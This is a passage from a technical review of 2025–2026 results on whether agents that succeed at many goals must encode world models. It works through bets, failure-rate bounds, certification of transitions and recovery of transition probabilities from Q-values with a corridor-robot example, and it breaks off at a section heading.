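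This fact was known long before the debate about world models. In *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, Raskin and Sankur (2014) studied how to find one controller that works in several environments without knowing which one it will face, such as a course of treatment for two populations of patients whom doctors can't tell apart. They cite earlier work showing that the states from which a controller can reach a target with probability 1 depend only on which transitions are possible. The same is true of safety goals, such as never entering the nursery, and of many goals about what happens infinitely often, such as returning to the charger forever. An agent that can meet such a goal with probability 1 doesn't need to know the transition probabilities to do so.

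Raskin and Sankur also describe a goal for which the right choice does depend on the probabilities. The controller must eventually choose between two actions, each correct in only one of the two environments. Before choosing, it can repeat another action as often as it likes and count the outcomes, whose frequencies differ between the environments. With enough repetitions, it reaches the target with a probability as close to 1 as desired in either environment. Because the same policy works in both, reading the policy doesn't reveal which environment is the real one. The either-or goals of the 2025 proof prevent this by making the agent commit with its first move.

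All of this depends on mistakes being reversible. If the corridor had an open stairwell at one end, the robot's best chance of reaching some targets would be below 1 and would depend on how risky each move is. Its choice of route could then reveal something about those risks.

### Deadlines and discounting

If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9, the wandering robot takes about 13.5 steps on average to get from position 0 to position 2, while a robot that always moves right takes 2.5. The wandering robot is therefore no longer optimal if the designer sets a deadline or discounts the reward, which means multiplying it by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay.

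A robot at position 2 has to reach the middle. It can move outward, which takes one successful right move, or inward, which takes two successful left moves. Cifuentes describes two policies, one for each route, that both reach the middle with probability 1. Without a time limit they tie, so the robot's choice between them reveals nothing. With a deadline of two steps, the choice depends on *p* and *q*. When *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9, a robot that starts outward succeeds with probability 0.96, and one that starts inward succeeds with probability 0.89. If *p* falls to 0.3, the probabilities become 0.51 and 0.84, and starting inward is better.

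Discounting has a similar effect. If *q* is 0.9 and γ is 0.5, the outward route is better when *p* is above about 0.29. The cutoff rises to about 0.42 when γ is 0.9, and approaches 0.45 as γ approaches 1. An investigator who could vary γ and see when the agent switches routes would narrow down *p*, much as the 2025 proof does by varying its threshold.

If the agent's preference about time is fixed, the whole family may still reveal very little. Suppose the robot always minimises its average travel time. A successful right move takes 1/*p* steps on average and a successful left move takes 1/*q*, so the robot compares routes by adding up these terms. The corridor has five targets, each with four other positions to start from, which makes 20 journeys. Across all of them, the robot's choice of route depends only on whether *p* is more than half of *q* and whether *q* is more than half of *p*.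 The journeys therefore distinguish only three cases, in which the ratio *p*/*q* is below ½, between ½ and 2, or above 2.

An observer who knows the layout and considers all values of *p* and *q* equally likely gains 1.5 bits of information from the entire family. The observer still can't tell a robot whose moves succeed 80 and 90 per cent of the time from one whose moves succeed 8 and 9 per cent of the time, because both take the same routes, although the second is ten times slower.

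### How much one optimal policy reveals

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, by researchers at Dovetail Research, gives an exact figure for a much broader class of goals. The researchers consider the 2025 goals unnatural and instead use a reward function, which assigns a payoff to each state. If an observer initially considers all possible environments equally likely, learning the optimal policy provides exactly |S| log₂ |A| bits of information about the environment, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions.

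The proof divides the space of all environments according to which policy is optimal. With five states and two actions, there are 2⁵ = 32 policies that depend only on the current state. For any two of these policies, swapping the effects of the two actions in every state where the policies differ turns each environment in which one is optimal into an environment in which the other is. The swap preserves volume, so all 32 policies are optimal in equally large parts of the space.

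The parts must also not overlap, or an optimal policy wouldn't identify a single part. The difference in value between two policies is a real-analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing, for any two policies, an environment in which they perform differently. Ties therefore occupy no volume, and learning the optimal policy reduces the possible environments to one thirty-second of the original space, a gain of five bits.

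For 20 states and 5 actions, the formula gives 20 × log₂ 5, or the roughly 46 bits mentioned earlier. Of the environment's 2,000 probabilities, 1,900 are free, because the probabilities for each state-action pair must sum to 1. The 46 bits therefore amount to about one bit for every 41 free probabilities, whereas specifying even one real number exactly takes infinitely many bits.

The payoffs don't affect this figure, as long as they are not all equal. Rewarding a single state and assigning 20 different payoffs both yield 46 bits. The result holds for discounted rewards, for totals over a fixed number of steps (with a minor condition when there is only one step) and for long-run averages. If an episode ends when the agent reaches a target, its action at the target no longer matters, and the figure by the same argument is 19 × log₂ 5, about 44 bits.

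Undiscounted goals of reaching a state don't fit this proof. In almost every environment in the space, each transition has a positive probability, so every policy eventually reaches every state. The difference in value between policies is therefore zero everywhere, and the argument that the parts don't overlap fails.

An observer who already expects "right" to move the robot right may learn less than 46 bits. That figure is exact only if the observer's initial beliefs treat all the actions alike. For any other initial beliefs, |S| log₂ |A| is only an upper limit. The proof also assumes an optimal agent, and the paper leaves open how much an observer could learn from a nearly optimal one.

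### Several policies and correlated goals

A goal-conditioned agent has a policy for each goal, so an observer can learn about the environment from all of them. One policy places the environment in one of |A|^|S| classes, and K policies together place it in one of at most |A|^(K|S|). Identifying one of N classes provides at most log₂ N bits, so K policies provide at most K|S| log₂ |A| bits. With one reward function for each of the 20 states, the limit is about 929 bits, or about half a bit for each free number. One bit per free number would require at least 41 policies.

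The limit can be reached only if all combinations of policies are equally likely. Each additional policy adds only what the observer couldn't have predicted from the previous ones. Doubling every payoff creates a new reward function with the same optimal policy, so that policy adds nothing. If two rewards favour neighbouring states, an agent far from both will usually take the same action for either, so its action there for the second reward adds little.

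Optimal policies for opposed rewards can reveal exactly the same information about the environment. In an environment with two states, A and B, and two actions, the best action in each state is the one more likely to lead to A if A has the higher payoff, and the other action if B does. An observer who knows one policy can therefore work out the other, so the two together provide only two bits instead of a possible four. Every other non-constant reward function leads to one of these two policies, so an agent that is optimal for all infinitely many reward functions still reveals only two bits. The environment has four free probabilities, and the observer can't put a guaranteed bound on any of them.

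With three or more states, an investigator can learn more than which action is better by changing the payoffs gradually and noting where the best action switches, because the switch point depends on the probabilities. This method needs an agent that responds correctly to small changes in its goals, and a long list of separate destinations doesn't provide such changes.

### Goals phrased in observations

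So far the agent has always known which state it is in. Real robots have only their sensors, and different places can look the same. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the transition probabilities at all.

Suppose all five positions in the corridor look identical. A goal such as "eventually see this wall" is met from the start, and "eventually see a window" is impossible. A goal may also prescribe moves, but the robot can always comply because it chooses its own moves. Neither its success at these goals nor its policy depends on *p* or *q*.

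Cifuentes's own theorem for partly hidden environments avoids this problem by defining goals in terms of the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. But this makes the goals less like ordinary tasks. If a robot's target is a camera image, for example, the robot achieves its goal anywhere that looks like the image.

Between these extremes, observations can reveal part of the environment. Suppose the robot can tell whether it is at an end of the corridor, but not which end. Its goal could be to reach an end and no longer see one at the next step. A successful move in either direction takes it away from the end, so it should choose the direction that succeeds more often. Its choice reveals which of *p* and *q* is larger, but not where the move leads. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer can recover in general.

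### When partial information is enough

One reply to all these results is that the missing information doesn't matter. If an agent can achieve its goals without knowing a probability, a partial model is the right one for it. The web agent described by Lu and colleagues, for example, has to be right about only a few critical steps.

The partial model may also contain a lot of information. In the experimental environment of Richens and colleagues, each action has at most five possible next states. If every action had exactly five, each of the 100 combinations of state and action would have 15,504 possible sets of next states, and a full map of which transitions are possible would contain about 1,400 bits. An agent with that map knows a great deal about how to get around, even without any estimate of the probabilities.

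The reply is convincing for an agent that we know is competent and that will keep its present goals. Lu and colleagues show why the first condition matters. Suppose an agent has a failure rate above 0.5 on every goal in some set of depth 10, and the best policy would achieve all these goals with certainty. Their Theorem 3.3 implies that one can construct an environment where at least one transition probability differs from the real one by more than 0.02, and where the same policy has a failure rate of at most 0.1 on the same goals. An observer who only assumed that the agent was competent could mistake this environment for the real one. The observer therefore needs independent evidence of how well the agent performs.

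The second condition matters because the agent's present goals may require only a map of possible moves, which doesn't include the probabilities that other tasks depend on. A robot with such a map can eventually deliver every parcel in the corridor. But if it then has to get from position 2 to the middle within two steps, it can't work out whether to go outward or inward.

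## Later proofs that need fewer or easier goals

The bets in the 2025 proof reveal the transition probabilities, but each bet takes 1,024 patterns to write down. A robot's errands may reveal nothing about those probabilities. In 2026, several researchers looked for conditions between these extremes. Cifuentes simplified the goals, Nayebi replaced the worst case with an average, and Lu and colleagues covered only part of the environment.

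### A run of successes against a run of failures

The original bets are long because they require a certain number of successes, which can occur in many orders. A bet on an unbroken run of successes is shorter because the run has only one order. Richens and colleagues already used such runs in their Algorithm 2, which is simpler than Algorithm 1 and produced their experimental results.

Suppose again that the corridor robot's right move from position 0 succeeds with probability *p* = 0.3. The investigator first offers a choice between betting on one success and betting on one failure. An optimal robot bets on the failure, so the investigator can infer that *p* is at most one half. The investigator then offers a choice between a run of ten failures and a run of *k* successes, starting with *k* = 1 and increasing *k* by one each time. As before, the robot declares its bet with its opening move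 and has to return to position 0 for every trial.

The probability of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. The probability of one success is 0.3 and of two in a row is 0.09, so the robot bets on the successes in both cases. The probability of three in a row is only 0.027, so the robot switches to betting on the failures at *k* = 3. Algorithm 2 assumes that the two options would be equally likely at *k* = 2.5, halfway between 2 and 3, and solves P²·⁵ = (1 − P)¹⁰ to get an estimate of about 0.276. An optimal robot would switch at 3 for any *p* between roughly 0.245 and 0.302, a somewhat narrower range than ten trials gave in the original proof.

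These goals still have a depth of at most 21, but their width has fallen from 1,024 to 2. The goal with 112 trials, which needed about 5 × 10³³ patterns, now consists of two sequences with at most 225 sub-goals each, so an agent could at least read it.

Cifuentes proves that, with this kind of comparison, a deterministic agent that is optimal on all goals of width 2 and depth up to 2*n* + 1 reveals every transition probability with an error of order log *n*/*n*, where *n* is now the number of trials. The error has the same order for any failure rate below one half, if the agent is competent up to depth 6*n* + 1. The proof uses the ratio α = log(1 − *p*)/log *p*. The agent's choice between *n* failures and *r* successes shows whether α is above or below *r*/*n*. In the example, the switch at 3 places α between 0.2 and 0.3, and its true value is about 0.296. Trying every *r* locates α to within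 1/*n*. Converting this into a range for *p* introduces the factor log *n*, because α responds only weakly to *p* when *p* is small.

Cifuentes calls this rate faster than Theorem 1's. It is faster than the general bound, where the error falls as 1/√*n*, but for an optimal agent the 2025 proof also gives a rate of 1/*n*, which is slightly better than log *n*/*n*. Because of the constants, the new proof's explicit bound is also larger than Theorem 1's until about 680 trials when *p* is 0.5. With 100 trials, it is 0.092, against 0.05 from Theorem 1. The new proof's main advantage is that its goals are simpler.

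Runs are also worse at detecting rare events. With ten trials, if *p* is below about 0.165, an optimal robot prefers ten failures even to a single success, so the estimate is zero. The cutoff for the original bets was 0.067.

A larger drawback is that the goals become almost impossible to achieve. In the original bets, the better option always wins at least half the time. Here, even the best possible policy wins less than 3 per cent of the time at the switching point. If the run of failures has 100 trials, it wins about three times in 10¹⁶ attempts. At that rate, a robot that learned from reward would never see a success, and no tester could measure its failure rate by counting wins. The robot could choose well only by working out which of two tiny probabilities is larger.

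A low failure rate on these goals is more informative, though. Each extra success multiplies the probability of the run by *p*, so a bet that is one step off can reduce the robot's chance of success by up to 70 per cent when *p* is 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4 under the original bets, but only at 3 or 4 under these. This is why a fixed failure rate leads to an error of order log *n*/*n* rather than 1/√*n*.

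### Agents that randomise

Theorem 1 covers only deterministic policies, but many trained agents choose actions at random with learned probabilities. Such an agent might bet on "at most 3" seven times out of ten and on "more than 3" otherwise. For such agents, Cifuentes returns to the original bets and checks which option the agent favours at each threshold *k*. The estimate comes from the largest *k* at which the agent is at least as likely to bet on "more than *k*" as on "at most *k*".

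The failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent can meet a limit of one half with bets that contain no information. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its opening move and then carries out the trials wins exactly half the time on every bet, since the two options have probabilities that sum to 1. No policy can win more than 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate never exceeds one half. A deterministic agent can't hedge like this, so Theorem 1 can allow any failure rate below 1.

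An agent with a lower failure rate must choose the better option more than half the time whenever the options' chances of success differ enough. With ten trials and *p* = 0.3, "more than 2" succeeds with probability 0.617, and an agent whose failure rate is at most 0.1 must choose it at least 74 per cent of the time. The error still falls as 1/√*n*, but reaching a given error takes more trials. For *p* = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, an error of at most 0.05 takes 220 trials, compared with 112 for a deterministic agent. The investigator also has to find the probability of each opening move, either by reading it from the program or by posing the same goal many times.

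Cifuentes finds this loss of precision natural and compares it with testing whether a number is prime, where the efficient deterministic test requires deeper theory than a randomised test, which relies on well-known facts about arithmetic. The theorem for goals of width 2 doesn't extend to agents that randomise, so the proof for those agents still needs the long lists.

### Agents that can't see where they are

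Randomness can help when an agent doesn't know which state it is in. Cifuentes describes an environment with three states, the first two of which look identical. Getting to the third requires one action in the first state and a different action in the second. A deterministic agent that reacts only to what it currently sees will keep repeating one action and never get there, while an agent that picks its actions at random will eventually get there with probability 1.

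The proof for hidden states uses the random wandering described earlier, which needs no sensors and still completes the trials with exactly the binomial probabilities. A robot that can't see the full state therefore has the same best achievable chances of success as one that sees everything, and the same bounds for randomising agents apply.

Cifuentes warns that a penalty for delay might make this result false. Suppose the robot is at position 0 and must bet on either two successes in a row or two failures in a row, ignoring the opening move. After a success the robot is at position 1 and has to get back, but after a failure it is already in place. Without this penalty, the best bet changes at *p* = 0.5. If every step of delay multiplies the payoff by 0.9, it changes at about 0.51 when *q* is 0.9 and at about 0.54 when *q* is 0.3, because a slow return makes the successes less attractive.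 The best bet then depends on *q* as well as *p*. If the positions were hidden, it would also depend on how well the robot could find its way back, and wandering at random would no longer be the best policy. Some version of the theorem might survive, but it would need a different proof.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that a partly hidden environment (POMDP) resets after each episode, so the same history can recur and an investigator can probe it repeatedly. They prove that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of what it will observe, not of the hidden transitions. Approximate resets add only a small, bounded error and greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

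### Low failure on average

The results described so far require an agent to do reasonably well on every goal in a family. Richens and colleagues successfully extracted world models from agents that did not meet this condition. In a paper for the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Nayebi proves theorems that require only a low average failure rate and also cover agents that randomise.

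For fully visible environments, the goals are the original either-or bets. The theorem assumes that every transition and every threshold *k* from 0 to *n* is equally likely, and that the agent's mean failure rate over this distribution is at most some δ̄.

The argument rests on an identity about a single bet. If the better option wins with probability ½ + *m*, then *m* is the margin of the bet. An agent that puts probability *w* on the worse option, and otherwise plays as well as possible, has a failure rate of

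*w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*).

With ten trials and *p* = 0.3, the margin at *k* = 1 is 0.351, so the failure rate is about 0.82*w*. At *k* = 2 the margin is only 0.117 and the failure rate is about 0.38*w*. When the margin is close to zero, betting the wrong way barely raises the failure rate, so a low failure rate is weak evidence of how the agent bets.

Nayebi therefore fixes a minimum margin γ. For bets with margins above γ, the failure rate limits how much probability the agent can put on the wrong choice. The proof treats all bets with smaller margins as wrong, but their number grows only as √*n*, so they make up a shrinking share of the thresholds as *n* grows. With γ = 0.25, the mean error over all transitions is at most about 1.7/√*n* + 1.5δ̄, plus a term of order 1/*n*.

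The estimate is also less sensitive to mistakes than Algorithm 1's. The investigator adds up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than *k*" over all thresholds, subtracts a half and divides the result by *n*. For the optimal robot with *p* = 0.3 this gives 0.25, as before. If the robot makes one mistake and bets on "at most 1" at *k* = 1, Algorithm 1 stops there and returns 0.05, whereas the new estimate is 0.15. A mistake at one threshold changes the new estimate by at most 1/*n*.

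Averaging over all transitions has a serious weakness in environments with many states. The probabilities of each action's outcomes sum to 1, so with 20 states the average transition probability is 0.05, and a "model" that sets every probability to zero has a mean error of only 0.05. Nayebi's theorem doesn't easily guarantee a smaller error. With 100 trials, a mean failure rate of 4 per cent and five equally likely outcomes for each action, the sharper form of its bound is about 0.09, even without the last term.

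An agent corresponding to this empty model chooses "at most *k*" for every transition, then wanders until it has completed the trials. This is usually the right choice because most transitions are rare or impossible, and the agent's mean failure rate is below 5 per cent with 20 states and below 0.1 per cent with 1,000. Yet a tester can't learn from its policy which transitions are likely. A low mean failure rate is therefore informative only if it is well below this agent's. A tester could draw more goals from the transitions that do occur, but would need to know something about the environment first.

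Even perfectly recovered transition probabilities would leave some questions unanswered. Suppose the robot moved right and failed. The probabilities don't determine whether moving left at that moment would have worked, because they don't specify whether the same chance event would have affected both moves. Nayebi shows that the answer to such a question can be yes in one environment and no in another with identical transition probabilities.

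### Bets on what the sensors will show

For partly hidden environments, Nayebi replaces goals about true states with bets on observations. Each test specifies a sequence of actions and a set of observations that may follow. The agent looks at the history so far and reports whether it expects the observations to fall in the set. The actions then follow as prescribed, so the agent's only decision is its forecast, and it succeeds if the forecast was right.

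The theorem for these bets works with any distribution of histories and tests the evaluator uses, but it requires a low mean failure rate under that distribution and a reasonable share of tests with a large margin. The likely answer should be "yes" for some of these large-margin tests and "no" for others, since otherwise an agent could do well by always giving the same reply. The mean probability of a wrong bet on the large-margin tests is then at most δ̄ divided by the product of their share and 4γ/(1 + 2γ). If δ̄ is 0.02, γ is 0.25 and half the tests have a large margin, the agent bets wrongly on those at most 6 per cent of the time. If only 3 per cent of the tests have a large margin, the limit is 100 per cent, so the theorem doesn't constrain the agent's bets.

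This affects what an agent must remember. Suppose the corridor robot has a sensor that detects only whether it is at an end, and that *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9. The robot starts in the middle, and the test is whether it will see an end after two right moves. The probability is 0.64. If it first tries one left move, the sensor still shows no end, but the probability falls to 0.064 because the robot is probably at position −1. The right answer changes from yes to no even though the current observation is the same.

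A robot that stores both histories as the same memory state must give the same answer, or the same mixture of answers, to both, so its average failure rate over the two is at least 0.22. Nayebi's Theorem 5 generalises this calculation. If an agent has a low failure rate on pairs of histories that end in the same observation, its memory must distinguish the two histories in most of the pairs that call for opposite, confident bets. So the agent needs some predictive information about its past, but not necessarily a complete record or a map of the hidden states.

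These bets don't reveal the probabilities themselves, even if the agent is optimal. Nayebi gives an example in which a hidden state determines whether the sensor will show only 0s or only 1s. The best answers to all possible tests are the same whether 0s have a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. To tell these apart, the investigator has to let the agent choose between betting on the test and taking a lottery ticket, and vary the ticket's known chance of winning. With ten lotteries at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal robot prefers the 0.64 test to the six lowest. The estimate is the share of lotteries it turns down, or 0.6.

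With *K* lotteries per test, the mean squared error of these estimates is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4*K*²). To guarantee a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.05 with 20 lotteries, the mean failure rate must be below about one in a thousand. The result gives only one prediction at a time. Nayebi also shows how to recover the rule for updating the predictions, which is closer to a full world model. This requires that the predictions for a fixed set of tests change linearly with each action and observation, and that a set of histories with sufficiently different predictions is available. Nayebi expects the method to be practical mainly for limited tasks that an operator can reset.

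The mix of tests also matters. If one kind of test makes up 1 per cent of the evaluation, a given average failure rate constrains the agent's memory for that kind 100 times more weakly than if the evaluation contained only that kind. Nayebi stresses that competence can require an agent to make only the distinctions that its tasks test. An agent can therefore have a low average failure rate and still know nothing about a rare but crucial step.

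### Uniform competence and its limits

Lu and colleagues study such steps. They keep a worst-case condition but apply it to one transition at a time, which they justify by proving that suboptimal agents can't be uniformly competent at goals of every depth. In the proof, the agent repeats a goal on which it falls short, and the shortfalls compound as in the earlier example of a hundred steps.

This argument has a gap because it assumes that the agent reuses its policy for the single goal when it is given the repeated goal. The repeated goal is a new goal, and a goal-conditioned agent may behave differently when it receives it. For example, the agent might fail at a single delivery but perform perfectly when asked for a hundred.

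The conclusion is still correct for these policies, for a simpler reason. They are deterministic and depend only on the goal and the current state. If such a robot starts at position 0 and is asked to move right immediately and, at some later time, to move left from position 0, it is certain to fail, because it always makes the same move there under the same goal. Its failure rate is therefore 1 on this goal of depth 2, since a robot with a memory is certain to succeed. The same construction works in any environment that meets the standard assumptions.

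Theorem 1 allows a policy to use the whole history, so this example doesn't affect it. The impossibility also doesn't extend to every suboptimal agent with a memory. An agent could be optimal for all goals except the corridor goal of reaching an end and then the middle, where it takes a route that succeeds with probability 0.8 instead of the one that succeeds with probability 0.9. Its failure rate is at most about 0.11 at every depth. This agent is contrived, and a real agent's errors probably would recur and compound over long tasks, so Lu and colleagues have a good practical reason to distrust uniform guarantees. But they have not shown that the agents in Theorem 1, which have histories and a fixed maximum depth, can't exist.

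### Certifying one transition

Lu and colleagues select the transition-specific goals that offer a choice between exactly *r* successes in *n* trials and exactly *r* + 1. With ten trials and *p* = 0.3, three successes are more likely than either two or four, so an optimal robot chooses three both at *r* = 2 and at *r* = 3. The first choice implies that *p* is at least 3/11, and the second implies that it is at most 4/11. The estimate is the midpoint, about 0.318.

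This proof finds the most likely number of successes instead of the median, which the original proof finds. Its goals aren't much shorter, because they must allow the successes in any order. If the order were fixed, every value of *r* would give the same comparison between *p* and 1 − *p*, and the answers would show only which was larger. At *r* = 3 the goal lists 330 patterns, and the number of patterns still grows exponentially with the number of trials.

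For a deterministic agent with a failure rate δ below one half on all *n* goals for the transition, the certification theorem gives

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/[2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

If δ is 0.1 and P is 0.5, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 takes 33 trials instead of the 112 needed under Theorem 1. However, the second term doesn't shrink as *n* grows, so in this example the bound never falls below 0.031, and Theorem 1 gives a tighter bound after about 240 trials. When there are many trials, *r* and *r* + 1 successes are almost equally likely near the peak, so a slightly imperfect agent can switch much too early or too late with little loss in its chance of success. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend their bound for small failure rates and moderate depths.

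The theorem applies only to transitions where the agent meets the condition, and the certification algorithm is supposed to find them. It gives the agent the goals, calculates the range of probabilities for which all the agent's bets would be acceptable at the chosen δ, and checks whether the true probability lies in that range. The tester must therefore supply the true probability or a very good estimate. Lu and colleagues suggest getting it from a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements.

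This makes the procedure an audit of the agent, not a way to learn about an unfamiliar environment, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. They add that once a transition has passed, estimating its probability from the bets no longer requires the true value. But the tester needed that value to certify the transition, so they already have a more accurate number than the estimate. An audit could still show, for example, whether a web agent has an accurate idea of how often a checkout form fails. Even then, the algorithm checks only the agent's first actions. An agent that bets correctly and then never carries out the trials would pass, although its actual failure rate is 1.

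Lu and colleagues tested agents that had learned from 4,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For δ = 0.01, 26 per cent of the sampled transitions passed with 25 trials, but only 3.2 per cent passed with 400. For δ = 0.15, the figures were 53.5 and 35 per cent. The recovered estimates were more accurate for the transitions that passed than for the rest. The test partly guarantees this, since a transition passes only if its true probability fits the agent's bets.

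Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail, because poor performance may come from bad planning and not from a bad model. In a further theorem, they warn against fitting a model to an incompetent agent on the assumption that it is competent, as in the earlier example where an observer mistakes one environment for another. They calculate how far such a model must be from the truth, but they assume that one exists, and it may not. If a robot answers an either-or goal with an opening move that belongs to neither option, it fails in every environment, and no choice of probabilities can make it look competent. The proof also covers only what happens within *n* steps, while the goals used for certification have no deadline. The warning is sensible, but the exact limit applies more narrowly than the theorem's wording suggests.

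### What the new goals have in common

The proofs relax different parts of the original condition, and no single theorem combines all the improvements.

| Result | Goals | Condition on the agent | What the bets reveal | What remains demanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cifuentes, width 2 | A run of successes or a run of failures | Deterministic, with a failure rate below ½ on every goal | All transition probabilities | Even the best policy almost always fails on long runs |
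| Cifuentes, random choices and hidden states | The original bets | Failure rate below ½ on every goal | All transition probabilities | Exponentially long goals about true states, with no time limit |
| Nayebi, visible states | The original bets, all equally likely | Low mean failure rate | Transition probabilities, with a bound on the mean error | The mean must be far below that of a constant bet |
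| Nayebi, hidden states | Forecasts of observations | Low mean failure rate, with enough large-margin tests | Likely observations, or their probabilities if there are graded lotteries | Very few mistakes over many finely graded bets |
| Lu and colleagues | Exactly *r* or *r* + 1 successes | Deterministic, with a failure rate below ½ on one transition's goals | One transition probability | The tester must know that probability to certify the agent |

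In all these families, the agent succeeds by judging correctly which of two outcomes is more likely. The movement that follows takes little or no skill, and in the forecasts of observations the agent doesn't choose it. None of the proofs shows that an agent competent at reaching places, delivering parcels or following a route must have a world model.

Lu and colleagues propose closing this gap by training agents on goals that isolate important transitions. These goals would focus on likely bottlenecks, the steps that many successful routes pass through. An agent trained successfully in this way would meet their condition by design. For any other agent, researchers would need to show that its ordinary tasks involve the same kind of comparison, at enough different odds to estimate a probability closely.

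## Experiments that recover a model from agents with known goals

Richens and colleagues tested their bets on simulated agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent first gathered experience by acting at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents at each of eleven amounts of experience. The researchers then offered every agent choices between runs of successes and runs of failures, at depths from 10 to 600, and estimated the transition probabilities from its opening moves alone. The mean errors for part of the range were as follows.

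| Maximum depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Most of the fall in error from 0.171 to 0.031 comes from the extra experience. Longer goals more than halved the error for the agents with the most experience but hardly helped those with only 500 steps, because testing an agent on longer goals can't reveal knowledge it lacks.

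Beyond depth 100, the remaining error is about as large as the error one would expect in the agent's own knowledge. In 2,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 20 times. If it estimates a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes, it will be off by about 0.07 on average. With 10,000 steps, it will be off by about 0.03. Both figures match the table, so the extraction seems to have lost almost none of the agent's knowledge. The match also suggests that the averages cover only transitions that can occur. On those transitions, a blank model with every probability set to zero would have an error of at least 0.2.

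Every agent failed some goals completely, so Theorem 1 guarantees nothing about them. Such failures arise easily. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.05 but never occurred in the agent's experience. The agent will prefer to try for 300 trials in a row without the outcome (a chance of about one in five million) rather than a single trial with it (one in twenty). It fails this goal almost completely, yet its estimate of the probability is only 0.05 too low. Richens and colleagues therefore looked at average failure instead. For each agent, they estimated the greatest depth at which its mean failure rate stayed at 0.04. The mean error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as in Theorem 1.

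However, these agents had explicit models by design. Each one built a model of the transition probabilities from its random experience, used it to work out which bet was better, and planned a route back to the state under test. The designers built in the ability to understand the bets, and no agent was trained on any goals. The experiment shows that the bets can recover an existing model, and that a low average failure rate can be enough. It doesn't test whether training on a narrow set of goals produces a model.

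### Reading values instead of choices

Letcher and colleagues came closer to that question in June 2026. They trained model-free agents, mostly on ordinary reach goals with discounting, and extracted a model from the agents' Q-values. The Q-value Q(*s*, *a*, *g*), the discounted reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* while pursuing goal *g*, obeys the Bellman equation,

Q(*s*, *a*, *g*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) M(*s*′, *g*),

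where the sum runs over all possible next states *s*′. M(*s*′, *g*) is the value of landing in *s*′. It consists of the immediate reward for arriving there plus γ times the reward to expect from then on.

An agent's Q-values can distinguish environments in which it makes the same choices. The corridor robot takes the same fastest routes whether its moves succeed 80 and 90 per cent of the time or 8 and 9 per cent. Suppose it is at position 1, gets a reward of 1 for reaching position 2, and discounts by γ = 0.9. Its Q-value for moving right is about 0.98 in the first case and 0.47 in the second. An investigator who knows the Q-value, γ and the reward can solve the Bellman equation for *p*, the probability that the move succeeds, and get 0.8 in the first case or 0.08 in the second.

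This works because the move has only two possible outcomes. With more outcomes, one number usually can't determine all the probabilities, and different environments can have identical values (the problem of value equivalence), as in the maze described earlier.

Each additional goal adds an equation. For a given state and action, P is the list of transition probabilities and Q is the list of Q-values, one for each goal. The table M contains the landing values, with a row for each goal and a column for each state. The Bellman equations then become MP = Q. The investigator can calculate M from the agent's values, its policy and the known rewards, so P is the only unknown.

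### The algebra of correlated goals

Suppose an action can lead to three states with probabilities P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which the investigator doesn't know. Two goals have the landing values (1, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.4, 0.4), so the agent's Q-values are 0.75 and 0.6. The equations are

*p*₁ + 0.5*p*₂ + 0.5*p*₃ = 0.75

0.8*p*₁ + 0.4*p*₂ + 0.4*p*₃ = 0.6.

The second equation is the first multiplied by 0.8, so it adds no information. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the first equation gives *p*₁ = 0.5, but *p*₂ and *p*₃ can take any values that sum to 0.5. A thousand more goals would not determine *p*₂ and *p*₃ if each goal gave the second and third states equal value.

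A goal with the values (0.5, 1, 0.5) does distinguish those states. Its Q-value is 0.65, so *p*₂ = 0.3 and *p*₃ = 0.2. Two suitably chosen goals are therefore enough for three outcomes.

Goals can also be so strongly correlated that they help only in theory. If the new goal had the values (1, 0.51, 0.5), its Q-value would be 0.753, and exact arithmetic would again give *p*₂ = 0.3. But an error of 0.001 in that Q-value would shift the estimate of *p*₂ by 0.1, compared with only 0.002 if the values were (0.5, 1, 0.5). Letcher and colleagues' error bound for random environments accounts for this with a factor that becomes very large when some goals are almost combinations of others.

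### P-learning

Letcher and colleagues solve the equations with a method they call P-learning. Q-learning takes the environment as given and adjusts the Q-values until they satisfy the Bellman equation. P-learning takes the Q-values as given and adjusts a candidate model instead. It starts from a guess for P, compares MP with Q, and changes P a little in the direction that reduces the difference:

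P ← P − αMᵀ(MP − Q),

where α is the step size and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The method needs no further contact with the environment. In continuous environments, a neural network takes the place of the list of probabilities.

If the goals determine P, the starting guess doesn't affect the result. Otherwise, the result depends partly on the guess. In the example with only the first two goals, suppose P-learning starts with a probability of one third for each state. Nothing in the equations distinguishes the second state from the third, so their probabilities stay equal. A version that keeps the probabilities positive and summing to 1 ends at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The even split between the second and third states comes from the investigator's guess and is no evidence about the agent. The plain version above ends at about (0.39, 0.36, 0.36), which sums to 1.11 and so isn't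 a set of probabilities.

Letcher and colleagues prove that with at least as many goals as states, almost any Q-values have exactly one best-fitting model, whether or not the agent has learned anything. This means a unique answer is not evidence of knowledge either, so the test is how accurate the model is.

### How many goals are enough

The number of goals needed depends mainly on how many outcomes each action can have.

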